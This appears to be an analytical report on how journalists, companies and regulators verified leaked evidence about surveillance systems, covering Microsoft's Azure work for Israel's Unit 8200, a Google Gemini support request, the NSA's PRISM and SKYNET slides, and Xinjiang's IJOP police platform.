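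The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy and says it does not look at their content in this kind of investigation. They could find out how much storage the ministry was using, but could not listen to any recordings. Emails between engineers may have described the recordings, but Microsoft has not published any of those emails.

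| Claim | Main evidence in August 2025 | What Microsoft's review added |
|---|---|---|
| The Israeli military stored data on Azure in the Netherlands | Leaked files | Evidence of the ministry's storage use there |
| The amount reached 11,500 terabytes | Leaked files | No published figure |
| The data included calls by millions of civilians | Unit 8200 sources, and files that mention audio | No examination of the content |
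| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes | Three Unit 8200 sources | No published finding |
| The military used Microsoft's AI services | Earlier press reports and Microsoft's own May statement | Evidence of use, with no details of the purpose |

Several news outlets reported that the review had found more than this. *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press story printed in The Financial Express, reported that the company had determined that its products were helping carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Dutch News' *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) reported that Smith had "admitted" it. Smith wrote that Microsoft wanted to ensure that nobody used its services for mass surveillance, which does not confirm that anyone had.

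Microsoft may have been blunter in private. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology for mass surveillance* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. The cut-off makes this believable, since a company would be unlikely to disable a military customer's services if it thought the customer had done nothing wrong. But Microsoft was also under pressure, and may have acted on strong suspicion alone. An engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May, and 60 investors had demanded a review of how it monitors customers.

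The review is only partly independent of the journalists' reporting, because Covington also read Microsoft documents, possibly some of the same ones. Where the two agree about storage, the review mainly authenticates the leak, which is still valuable because it makes forgery very unlikely. Microsoft also had commercial reasons to find nothing, so its confirmation is more convincing than one from a critic of Israel would have been. The ministry's storage use is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing data, unless the IDF was not counting rented storage.

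Microsoft had searched its records in the spring and found nothing. By August it knew which unit, country and type of data to look at. Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access". A supplier's failure to find violations is therefore weak evidence of compliance if nobody has told the supplier where to look.

### The recordings leave the Netherlands

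Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the country within days of the Guardian's first article. The newspaper reported the move in September and put the archive's size at up to 8,000 terabytes (quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*). Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up the data, and that the army had lost no operational capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

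Microsoft announced the Covington review nine days after the article. If the reported timing is right, much of the archive may have been gone before the lawyers began, and permission to open it would have come too late. The IDF could not remove Microsoft's billing records and emails. To see the content, a verifier would need the supplier to preserve a copy before the customer learned of the allegation. Here the reporters had asked both Microsoft and the IDF for comment before publishing, so both had some warning.

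Berger sees the affair as a sign of how much power suppliers have gained. He borrows the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's term "surveillance intermediaries" for companies that governments depend on for surveillance and that can therefore restrain it. He argues that this ability matters because courts often defer to governments on national security. But he warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common.

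In 2022, before the leak, an internal Israeli Justice Ministry opinion warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Microsoft is not part of Project Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract, which went to Google and Amazon. Those two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel so that foreign regulators could not reach the data. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in 2026, according to The Decoder, that defence units had already shifted large portions of their cloud work to them. A state that expects others to check its conduct can choose a supplier they cannot question, or buy its own servers. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that buying servers would have been cheaper in the first place.

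### Staff who know more than headquarters

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary does not give the ministry's answer.

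The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, and better guidance for employees. It also said it would look at how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Employees with these clearances can learn what a military customer is doing, but secrecy rules can stop them from telling their employer. A company can therefore sincerely deny knowing about a violation that some of its own employees know about.

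Microsoft seems to have had a problem of this kind in Israel. In May 2026 Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was stepping down after headquarters investigated whether the subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. Several governance managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures, so the evidence linking them to Unit 8200 comes from press reports.

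Microsoft employees can now report concerns anonymously through the Trusted Technology Review section of the company's integrity portal, and Microsoft says that its policies against retaliation apply. This could help an engineer who is worried about what a customer is doing but does not trust the local managers. But the reports still go to the company that profits from the contract, and Microsoft has not said how many it has received or what it did about them.

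Some employees have gone to outsiders instead. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. The complaint cited employees who alleged that Microsoft had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reported that the regulator had confirmed it was assessing the complaint. Cloud companies routinely help customers move data, so the transfer alone does not prove that Microsoft was hiding anything. Messages showing that staff knew why the customer wanted the data moved quickly would be much stronger evidence.

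### The Dutch complaint

On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over a different system. They submitted internal documents from a whistleblower at the company, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The documents link data at Microsoft's site in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, to Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to travel for work, family visits or medical care. Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their phone's location switched on, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*.

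Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud. Its specialist Nimrod Adam said that servers in the Netherlands consistently processed requests for functions ranging from surveillance to authentication. Outsiders could test this claim more easily than the claims about the call archive, because Palestinians have the app on their phones and a technician can see which servers it contacts.

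The groups also say the app collects more personal data than it needs, possibly including fingerprints and facial recognition data, and shares it with Israeli intelligence. Amnesty's finding about where the servers are neither confirms nor refutes these claims. Microsoft called the accusations unfounded, according to *НКО обвинили Microsoft в помощи властям Израиля со слежкой за палестинцами* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet RT summarised a Politico report.

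The two privacy complaints could produce better evidence than Covington did. Under EU law, data protection authorities can require a company to give them access to the personal data itself, and they can fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for certain violations. But they cannot compel an Israeli intelligence officer to explain what he did with the data. If a customer has already removed its files, the authorities, like Covington, will have to rely on what the supplier kept.

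### A support request to Google

Authentic evidence from a supplier can also show very little. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (February 2026) described a confidential complaint that a former Google employee had filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The complaint contained internal records of a customer support request from July 2024.

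Someone with an IDF email address asked for help with Gemini, Google's AI model, which sometimes failed to identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name on the request matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company identified in the complaint as an IDF contractor. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer said the problem had resolved itself.

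At the time, Google's published AI principles ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company dropped both pledges in February 2025. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors by breaking rules it had also described in federal filings. The SEC can consider that argument without finding out what the Israeli army did with the software. It does not have to investigate every complaint, and it declined to comment on this one.

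Google did not dispute that the exchange happened. Its spokesperson said staff had answered "a general use question" with standard help desk information and given no further technical assistance. So there is little reason to doubt that somebody with an Israeli military email address tried Gemini on aerial footage and that Google tried to help.

The complaint also asserts that the work was connected to operations in Gaza, but cites no specific evidence. The records, as the Post described them, do not show where the drone footage was filmed, whether CloudEx was testing a product or supporting a unit in combat, or whether any officer acted on the results. Most armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2024 were Israel's own, so the list of objects would suit a general test, or use on another front, at least as well as a search for Hamas fighters. It is also unclear whether Google broke its rules, because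 an army can use software that recognises soldiers in video to keep track of its own troops as well as to prepare an attack.

Google's main defence was that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which it said made meaningful use impossible. The Post noted that one of Google's video services tracks objects for free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 a month would cover about 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes, though Gemini may have cost more or less. One drone filming around the clock would produce 720 hours a month, so the bill fits a trial much better than continuous surveillance. But 39 hours is enough to examine selected clips, and the principles, as the Post summarised them, made no exception for small customers.

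The spending figure also covers only the account that sent the request. The complaint alleges that a Google employee copied on the request worked on the IDF's own Google Cloud account. If so, the army may have been using Google's AI through another account. The Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after 7 October 2023. Google could check its records for all of these accounts, as Microsoft did for the ministry's, but its statement addresses only one of them.

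## The Snowden files and machine learning in American surveillance

The files that Edward Snowden copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA) included slides in which NSA staff described their own programmes, but journalists and campaigners misread two of the best-known sets. One was about PRISM, through which the NSA obtains emails and other messages from American internet companies. The other was about SKYNET, an experiment in using machine learning to find al-Qaeda couriers.

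### How journalists checked the files

Snowden was a 29-year-old contractor at the NSA when he gave classified documents to the Guardian and The Washington Post in 2013. The United States later charged him with espionage offences. The Guardian sent its reporter Ewen MacAskill to Hong Kong to find out whether Snowden was genuine. In *Edward Snowden, whistleblowing and the meaning of trust*, MacAskill (2017) recalled that he packed for a two-day trip but stayed for ten days.

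On 5 June the Guardian published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. Before publication the newspaper asked the NSA, the White House and the Justice Department for comment, and all three declined. The next day it reported on PRISM and said it had verified the 41-slide presentation behind the story. The article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US, by The Guardian US* (2014), doesn't explain how. The Post also got the presentation from Snowden, so the two newspapers did not corroborate each other.

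On 6 June, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, condemned the "unauthorized disclosure" of a legal programme. Two days later he issued a fact sheet, reproduced in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013), that confirmed PRISM by name. Establishing how the programme worked took much longer.

### PRISM and the companies' servers

One slide described PRISM as "Collection directly from the servers of these U.S. Service Providers" and listed nine, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The Guardian concluded that the NSA could "directly and unilaterally seize" messages from the companies' servers. The Post reported that the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers". Several of the companies denied giving any government agency direct access, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM.

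The fullest official account came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) explains the procedure step by step:

1. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send a company a written directive, which it can challenge in a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.
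2. The NSA chooses a foreigner outside the United States and a *selector* that this person uses, such as an email address.
3. The FBI sends the selector to the company on the NSA's behalf.
4. The company must hand over messages sent to or from that selector.

The Guardian was wrong to report that the NSA did not need to ask the companies for messages, but right that it did not need individual court orders. The court approves the categories of information that the government may seek and the rules for choosing targets, but not each target. The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people under this law in 2013.

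The presentation contained evidence against the first reading. It showed the FBI as an intermediary and described access as "100% dependent on ISP provisioning", meaning the internet companies had to supply the data. The Guardian quoted this phrase in the same article. The slide about servers may have been shorthand for analysts, who needed to tell messages held by a company from those intercepted on internet cables. Outside engineers could have pointed this out, but the Post reproduced only four of the 41 slides.

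The Post began to revise its story within a day. It added that the NSA author might have been imprecise. It also cited another classified report, which described staff sending instructions to equipment at "company-controlled locations" instead of to the companies' servers. But the version in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* (2014) still opens with the sentence about tapping directly into central servers.

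The Post also dropped its statement that the companies "participate knowingly", as The Next Web's *WaPost backtracks on claim tech companies ‘participate knowingly’ in PRISM data collection* (2013) reported on 7 June. This change probably made the story less accurate, because Clapper stated in his fact sheet the next day that the government obtained the data with the provider's knowledge. Apple could have known about the legal demands without knowing the NSA's internal name for the system that handled them.

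A few days later, intelligence sources told the Post that the slide was technically inaccurate but matched analysts' experience, because they could enter a request and receive the results without dealing with the company's staff. *How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?* (2013) criticized the Post for not telling readers about its first round of changes, the Guardian for not altering its article at all, and both newspapers for not asking an independent technical expert to examine Snowden's claims.

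An attentive reader could therefore have had a roughly correct picture within about a week, but the board's account appeared almost 13 months after the first reports. In the meantime, the confusion had returned. In March 2014 the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, testified to the board about the companies' role, and some coverage suggested that the companies had lied in 2013. Techdirt's *Don't Fall For Misleading Story Being Spread By NSA* objected that they had denied giving direct access, which is different from denying that they obeyed legal orders.

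### SKYNET and seven known couriers

In May 2015 the American news site The Intercept published two NSA presentations about SKYNET. One of them, published as *SKYNET* (2015), describes call records that the NSA acquired in bulk from major Pakistani phone companies. Analysts searched the records for travel and calling habits. For example, they looked for people who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, who often swapped SIM cards, or who only received calls.

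The other presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), reports an experiment in which analysts started with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identifiers that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find phones used in similar ways among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used 80 features of each phone's activity, such as how often it moved between cell towers and how many calls it received a day.

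They first tried averaging the couriers' features and looking for phones close to the average. This worked badly, so they turned to a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and the trees' combined votes give each phone a score.

To test the method, the analysts held back one courier's phone, trained the software on the other six and a sample of random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the phone they had held back. They repeated this for each of the seven couriers. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, which was reasonable because couriers are rare.

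Such a test gives two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of couriers that the software fails to flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary phones that it flags. A stricter cut-off lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. The analysts compared their methods at the cut-off where the software missed half the couriers. They later improved the random forest by adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

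| Method | False-alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | False alarms among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with examples from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The third column multiplies the false-alarm rate by 55 million. As with Lavender, even a tiny rate means thousands of false alarms. If 100 of the phones' users were couriers, the best version would find 50 of them and flag 4,400 other phones, so only one flagged phone in 89 would belong to a courier. With 1,000 couriers, about one flagged phone in ten would.

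Israeli officers gave Lavender's error rate as 10% of the names it flagged, whereas SKYNET's 0.008% is a share of all the ordinary phones in the sample. In the example with 100 couriers, 99% of SKYNET's flags would be wrong. The 10% and 0.008% figures therefore can't be used to compare the two systems' accuracy.

### How good was the test?

The 50% miss rate is based on seven phones. If the software caught four of them, its true catch rate for similar couriers could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The slides also do not show that the seven phones belonged to seven people. If one courier used two of them, the software could have learned his habits from one phone before the analysts tested it on the other, which would make the test too easy. The false-alarm rate is less uncertain, but 0.008% of the 100,000 random phones in the test is only eight phones. By chance alone, the true number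 of false alarms among 55 million could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

For the additional training examples, the analysts kept only those phones from the intelligence reports that had "interesting" travel patterns, so the software may have learned their idea of how a courier travels. Some of these phones may also have been under surveillance already, and the slides do not mention removing them from the 55 million that the software then ranked. If they remained, they would tend to score highly because the software had trained on them, and the increase from five to 21 would look more impressive than it was.

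Even without this problem, the count of 21 measures agreement with earlier suspicions, not the number of couriers found. A random selection of 500 phones would have contained fewer than one under surveillance, so the software clearly did better than chance at selecting phones already under surveillance. But according to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

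The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The analysts illustrated their findings with a slide that labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. A journalist who travels to meet militants may well use his phone the way a courier does, so even a correct match in behaviour would not show that he worked for al-Qaeda.

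The slide that labelled a journalist a terrorist also gave his watch-list number. As The Intercept pointed out, this suggests that the government already had a file on him before SKYNET flagged his phone. The label probably came from that file rather than from the algorithm, and the presentation gives no evidence to support the label.

### Did SKYNET kill thousands of people?

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published data scientist Patrick Ball's criticism of the slides. Ball, who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" and argued that a flaw in the training made the results unsound. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the criticism alongside an estimate that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer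 Target Innocents?* (2016) made the more cautious claim that the software might have mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis.

The slides support Nextgov's version if "mislabelled" means only flagged for an analyst's attention. The analysts ran the software on all 55 million phones, and its tested error rates imply thousands of false alarms at that cut-off. But they used the cut-off to compare methods, and the slides do not show that anyone acted on every phone above it. The results discussed in the slides came from the top 100 and top 500 phones.

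The evidence for deaths is much weaker. The presentation dates from June 2012, eight years into the period covered by the death toll, and describes its findings as preliminary. It calls the number of phones already under surveillance "hopefully indicative" of how the detector would perform in practice. It does not mention drones or strikes. Nothing connects the 4,400 false alarms to the number of people killed, although the two figures are similar. The earlier version would have produced 99,000 false alarms, about 25 times the highest estimate of deaths, so the United States did not attack everyone whom that version would have flagged.

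The NSA's vocabulary makes the slides easy to misread. PCLOB explains in its account of the law behind PRISM that the government "targets" a person and "tasks" that person's selector when it collects communications. The SKYNET analysts were most likely using the same surveillance terms when they wrote about "nontargets" and "tasked selectors". The broader presentation includes a "human in the loop", but this person evaluated travel reports and decided which deserved attention, so the slide is not evidence about who approved strikes.

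There is still some reason to suspect a connection between SKYNET and drone strikes. The former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and from where. The Intercept reported that other Snowden documents showed drone operators finding targets partly through phone tracking and metadata. SKYNET could have produced leads that contributed to a strike. It could also have been used to follow couriers to the leaders they visited, which is how American intelligence had found bin Laden. In that case, the agency would have had a reason to keep a courier alive.

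In the Guardian, Martin Robbins challenged the accounts in Ars Technica and The Intercept, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, published by Just Security, reviewed the exchange and called it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone and more probable that analysts combined its results with other intelligence. It concluded, however, that nobody could know without more openness about the drone programme.

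The slides are very strong evidence that the NSA built and tested a courier detector, but almost no evidence about its role in strikes, because analysts would have prepared much the same presentation whether or not anyone later used the results to kill. The rule for acting on such a lead was also unclear. Just Security noted that an addition to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, while the Pentagon's manual at the time rejected any such legal presumption.

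### What official bodies confirmed

The fullest official confirmation came from inquiries that politicians requested because of the leak. A week after the first article, a bipartisan group of senators asked the oversight board to investigate the phone-records programme and the law behind PRISM. The board had already planned in March 2013 to examine that law, but the disclosures made the work more urgent and helped make the findings public. The board persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify many facts for its report on PRISM. The agencies also reviewed a draft for classified material, so the board could publish only what they agreed to release. For instance, they did not declassify the names of the companies in PRISM.

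The inquiries filled gaps in the leaked documents. The Guardian could not tell whether the three-month Verizon order was a one-off. A summary of the board's first report, reprinted in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), confirmed that the court renewed the order behind the programme about every 90 days. The board found fundamental flaws in that programme, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law did not authorise it. By contrast, the board considered PRISM clearly lawful. It found no evidence of intentional abuse, though it thought some parts of the wider programme came close to the constitutional limit.

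In December 2012 Senator Christopher Coons complained that the public knew the surveillance court had found a violation of the law but could not learn why. The board's report later described what was very probably the same ruling, which concerned the interception of internet traffic on cables, not PRISM. The NSA's equipment collected bundles of data that could contain several messages, including some unrelated to a target. The government at first failed to explain this to the court, which misunderstood the programme for over two years before finding part of it unconstitutional.

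As with SKYNET, the court was dealing with a small percentage of a very large total. The NSA was collecting about 26.5 million internet transactions a year from the cables. Up to 0.197% of the intercepted communications could have been between people inside the United States, whom the law barred the NSA from targeting. That would be up to roughly 52,000 a year, and the court itself referred to tens of thousands.

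No inquiry of this kind examined SKYNET, perhaps because the phones it scanned were in Pakistan and the senators were worried about Americans. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about it. Zaidan sued the government in 2017, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. Government lawyers objected that he could not rely on a purportedly classified document, even though it was publicly available online. The judge let him cite it but dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The ruling does not authenticate the slides, because at that stage the judge had to assume that Zaidan's plausible factual claims were true.

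A second journalist in the same suit, Bilal Abdul Kareem, relied on five bombings he had survived in Syria, not on SKYNET. The judge allowed part of his case to continue, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021 for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither man's case got far enough for a court to examine how the government used SKYNET.

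## Leaked Chinese files on automated policing in Xinjiang

The Snowden leaks led to official inquiries, but nobody could expect the same in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where the government controls the press and the courts and restricts outside inspections. From 2017 the authorities interned perhaps more than a million people, mostly Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, in what they called vocational training centres. Police used software to help pick them out. Outsiders know how the software worked mainly from a copied phone app, smuggled documents and files that a hacker took from police computers.

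### The police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is software that combines data about residents from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles and officials' home visits. When it flags something as abnormal, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer finds the person, asks set questions, sometimes searches their phone, and reports whether they seem suspicious.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes this routine in the most detail. The organisation got a copy of the officers' app in early 2018 and did not name the source of the copy. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app to see what tasks officers were given. Triggers for an investigation included using a phone registered to someone else, consuming more electricity than normal and leaving one's home area without police permission. The app also listed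 36 types of people for officers' attention and 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp.

Human Rights Watch showed screenshots to a person who knew the app, and he recognised it. The organisation also traced the app to a company that then belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. Government procurement notices name another of the group's companies as the supplier of the IJOP. Since the notices did not come from whoever gave Human Rights Watch the app, they independently support its authenticity.

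The researchers had no password, so they never saw the app with real data in it, and the sample missions in its code appear to be mock-ups. The code also contained a facial recognition log-in from the Chinese company Face++ that could have misled them. Human Rights Watch established separately that the log-in did not work, and Face++ denied any link with the IJOP.

The central system, which flags people, remained "largely a black box" to Human Rights Watch. Much of it seemed to follow simple if-then rules, such as ordering an investigation when a car's driver is not its registered owner. The researchers could not tell how much it also used more advanced analysis. A commitment on AI use that covered only machine learning might therefore not apply to many of these checks.

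### The China Cables

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, which consist of a nine-page manual for running the camps, four police bulletins about the IJOP and a court document. The manual and the bulletins date from 2017 and are classified "secret".

ICIJ said that the documents came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. One of them described her part in *Witness Statement* (Abdulahad, 2022), which she gave to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. She said she received a file on 23 June 2019 from someone outside China, who had it from a source inside. She posted one page on Twitter, with the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official when the documents were written. Two researchers, Adrian Zenz and Rian Thum, asked her to take it down so that the documents could be authenticated first. She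 later reported death threats. ICIJ's *Uighur Woman Tells Dutch Newspaper She Shared Leaked Chinese Government Documents* says that ICIJ does not comment on its sources and that Zenz denied giving it the files. The public record therefore does not show every step between the original source and the journalists.

James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents who worked for an American intelligence contractor, told ICIJ that the leaked files matched the official templates in every respect. Former detainees corroborated the contents. Bulletin No. 2 gives a total of 75 people with foreign nationality who were then in China and breaks it down by country. The figures for the 12 countries add up to 75, though a careful forger would have made sure of that too.

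Bulletin No. 14 gives the clearest evidence of how police used the system's output. In one week of June 2017, the IJOP produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Within days, officials had sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, about two-thirds of the list in total. According to the bulletin, others were not detained because police could not find some of them, some had died while other people went on using their identity cards, and some students and government officials were "difficult to handle".

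The bulletin shows that being on the list usually led to detention, but not how the software compiled the list or how closely anyone examined each case. It therefore doesn't establish Mulvenon's description of the IJOP as a machine that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. Officers who investigated everyone properly under a very broad rule could have produced similar numbers.

Under Bulletin No. 2, Uyghurs abroad for whom "suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out" were to go into "concentrated education and training" as soon as they returned. This broad rule did not require police to show that anyone was dangerous, and none of the leaked documents defines terrorism. Under Bulletin No. 20, local officials were to screen almost two million users of the phone app Zapya for links to terrorist groups.

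Human Rights Watch thought that many, and perhaps all, of the surveillance practices it found violated Chinese law. If so, the bulletins are secret orders that override published law, the problem Harack and colleagues described, and evidence that officers followed them would be evidence of a violation.

The manual is weaker evidence of what happened inside the camps. It required staff to let detainees phone their relatives every week and to "never allow abnormal deaths". Testimony from former detainees suggests that staff widely ignored the rule on phone calls, and one woman told an American commission that she had seen nine women die in detention. Without this testimony, a reader could mistake the manual's safeguards for an account of how detainees were treated.

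### The Xinjiang Police Files

In 2022 Zenz, who works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, published a far larger collection. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) reports that an anonymous person hacked into police computers in two Xinjiang counties, Konasheher and Tekes, and sent Zenz the files without conditions. The leak apparently came from an outsider. A hacker is less likely than an insider to select only documents that support a complaint, but also less able to explain what the documents mean.

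The collection holds tens of thousands of files, including officials' speeches, police instructions and 5,074 photographs of people whom police had taken to stations or detention centres. Zenz's team calculated from the spreadsheets that at least 12% of ethnic minority adults in Konasheher, about 23,400 people, were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2017 and 2018. The IJOP had recommended just over 10,000 of them for detention or closer examination.

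The platform had flagged about 43% of the people interned in Konasheher County, and the files record no such recommendation for the rest. This suggests that police also found detainees in other ways, or that the records were incomplete. The figure is not comparable with the two-thirds in Bulletin No. 14, which is the share of flagged people who were detained, and it doesn't measure how many residents the software flagged but police did not detain.

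Individual records show how a flag could lead to detention. The IJOP marked a 14-year-old girl as a "Type 12 person", meaning someone connected to an existing police case. Officials at first spared her because she was a schoolchild, but detained her in September 2017. The system flagged a 21-year-old woman on 25 June 2017, when she was nursing a baby. Police detained her 54 days later, and she received a 16-year sentence. In both cases people made a temporary exception and decided when to act on the flag, which suggests that the system was not fully automatic.

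### How far the checks were independent

Zenz compared the files with each other and with outside material. Some of these checks are worth much more than others.

| Check | Result | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| People in the photographs against spreadsheets in the collection | 4,989 identified | None, because both came from the hacker |
| Identity numbers against local government files that Zenz obtained in 2019 | 195 matches | A separate source, but the same researcher |
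| Identity numbers against Xinjiang government web pages | 9 matches | Strong |
| Identity numbers against a facial recognition company's exposed database | 3 matches | Strong |
| Identity numbers against a public database of victims | 2 matches | Uncertain, because Zenz's earlier files supplied nearly half its entries on this period |

A small number of matches with public sources does not count against the files. Zenz argues that a forger would have relied more on numbers that were already public. But the matches show only that the people are real, because someone with a genuine population register could have added a false column saying who was in a camp.

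Other evidence makes that unlikely. Official reports confirm that the security minister, Zhao Kezhi, spoke in Urumqi, the regional capital, on the date given in the files. A county website confirms the career and date of birth of a senior Konasheher police officer. The files also contain a complete copy of a classified document that The New York Times had received separately, in the leak known as the Xinjiang Papers. Satellite images and construction tenders match the locations of the camps. According to Vice, media partners including Der Spiegel verified files partly by working out where photographs had been taken.

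Relatives can sometimes check whether a person named in a leaked file is in custody, which a forger could not learn from a population register. Chen and Deniz (2022) described a case involving a different leaked police list. A Uyghur woman in Turkey, surnamed Abdureshid, found her younger brother on it with a prison sentence of 15 years and 11 months. The Chinese embassy in Ankara had confirmed the same sentence. A forger is unlikely to have guessed that figure, but might have heard it from the family. One match doesn't validate the whole list, but here the confirmation came from the government that the list incriminates.

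The leaks are also not fully independent of each other. Abdulahad testified that the China Cables and the Karakax List, a spreadsheet published in 2020 with reasons for the internment of 311 people, were two halves of one file. A verifier should treat them as a single source when checking for fabrication. Zenz's own table of leaked and semi-public documents from Xinjiang lists him as a publisher of six of the eight releases. An important exception is the Urumqi Police Database, with about 250 million entries, which The Intercept reported in 2021. It contains records from checkpoints and police meetings and helped to show how the authorities flag "suspicious" people.

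### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". In the statement ICIJ quoted, the embassy said there were no detention camps and "no such documents or orders". It said the training centres existed to prevent terrorism, that trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed", and that they could go home regularly. It credited the policy with three years without a terrorist attack. The quoted passages do not mention the IJOP, although the journalists had asked about the surveillance programme.

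The manual contradicts the government's claim that detainees could go home, because it allowed them to leave only for illness or "other special circumstances", with staff watching them. The government's concern about terrorism did have a basis, since Uyghur attackers had killed civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. The leaks do not disprove that the authorities feared terrorism, but they show how little evidence police needed to detain someone.

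DW's *China* reports that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the Police Files as "cobbled-together material" from "anti-China forces smearing Xinjiang". Zenz answered that faking so many such images would be much harder than faking documents. That was a strong argument in 2022, but software can now generate thousands of convincing portraits, so future leaks will need other evidence that they are authentic.

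The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* asks more specifically how peer review could have established that the files were authentic. The journal replied that two academic experts had reviewed the article without knowing its author, and that both had access to the metadata, the technical information stored with each file. This helps answer the charge of carelessness, but it does less to explain how reviewers could authenticate the files. Zenz acknowledged that the detainees' photographs have no camera metadata, and suggested that processing had removed it or that the camera had been connected directly to a police computer. The dates come from the filenames, which anyone can edit. The reviewers could judge whether Zenz's methods were sound, but they did not see the police computers.

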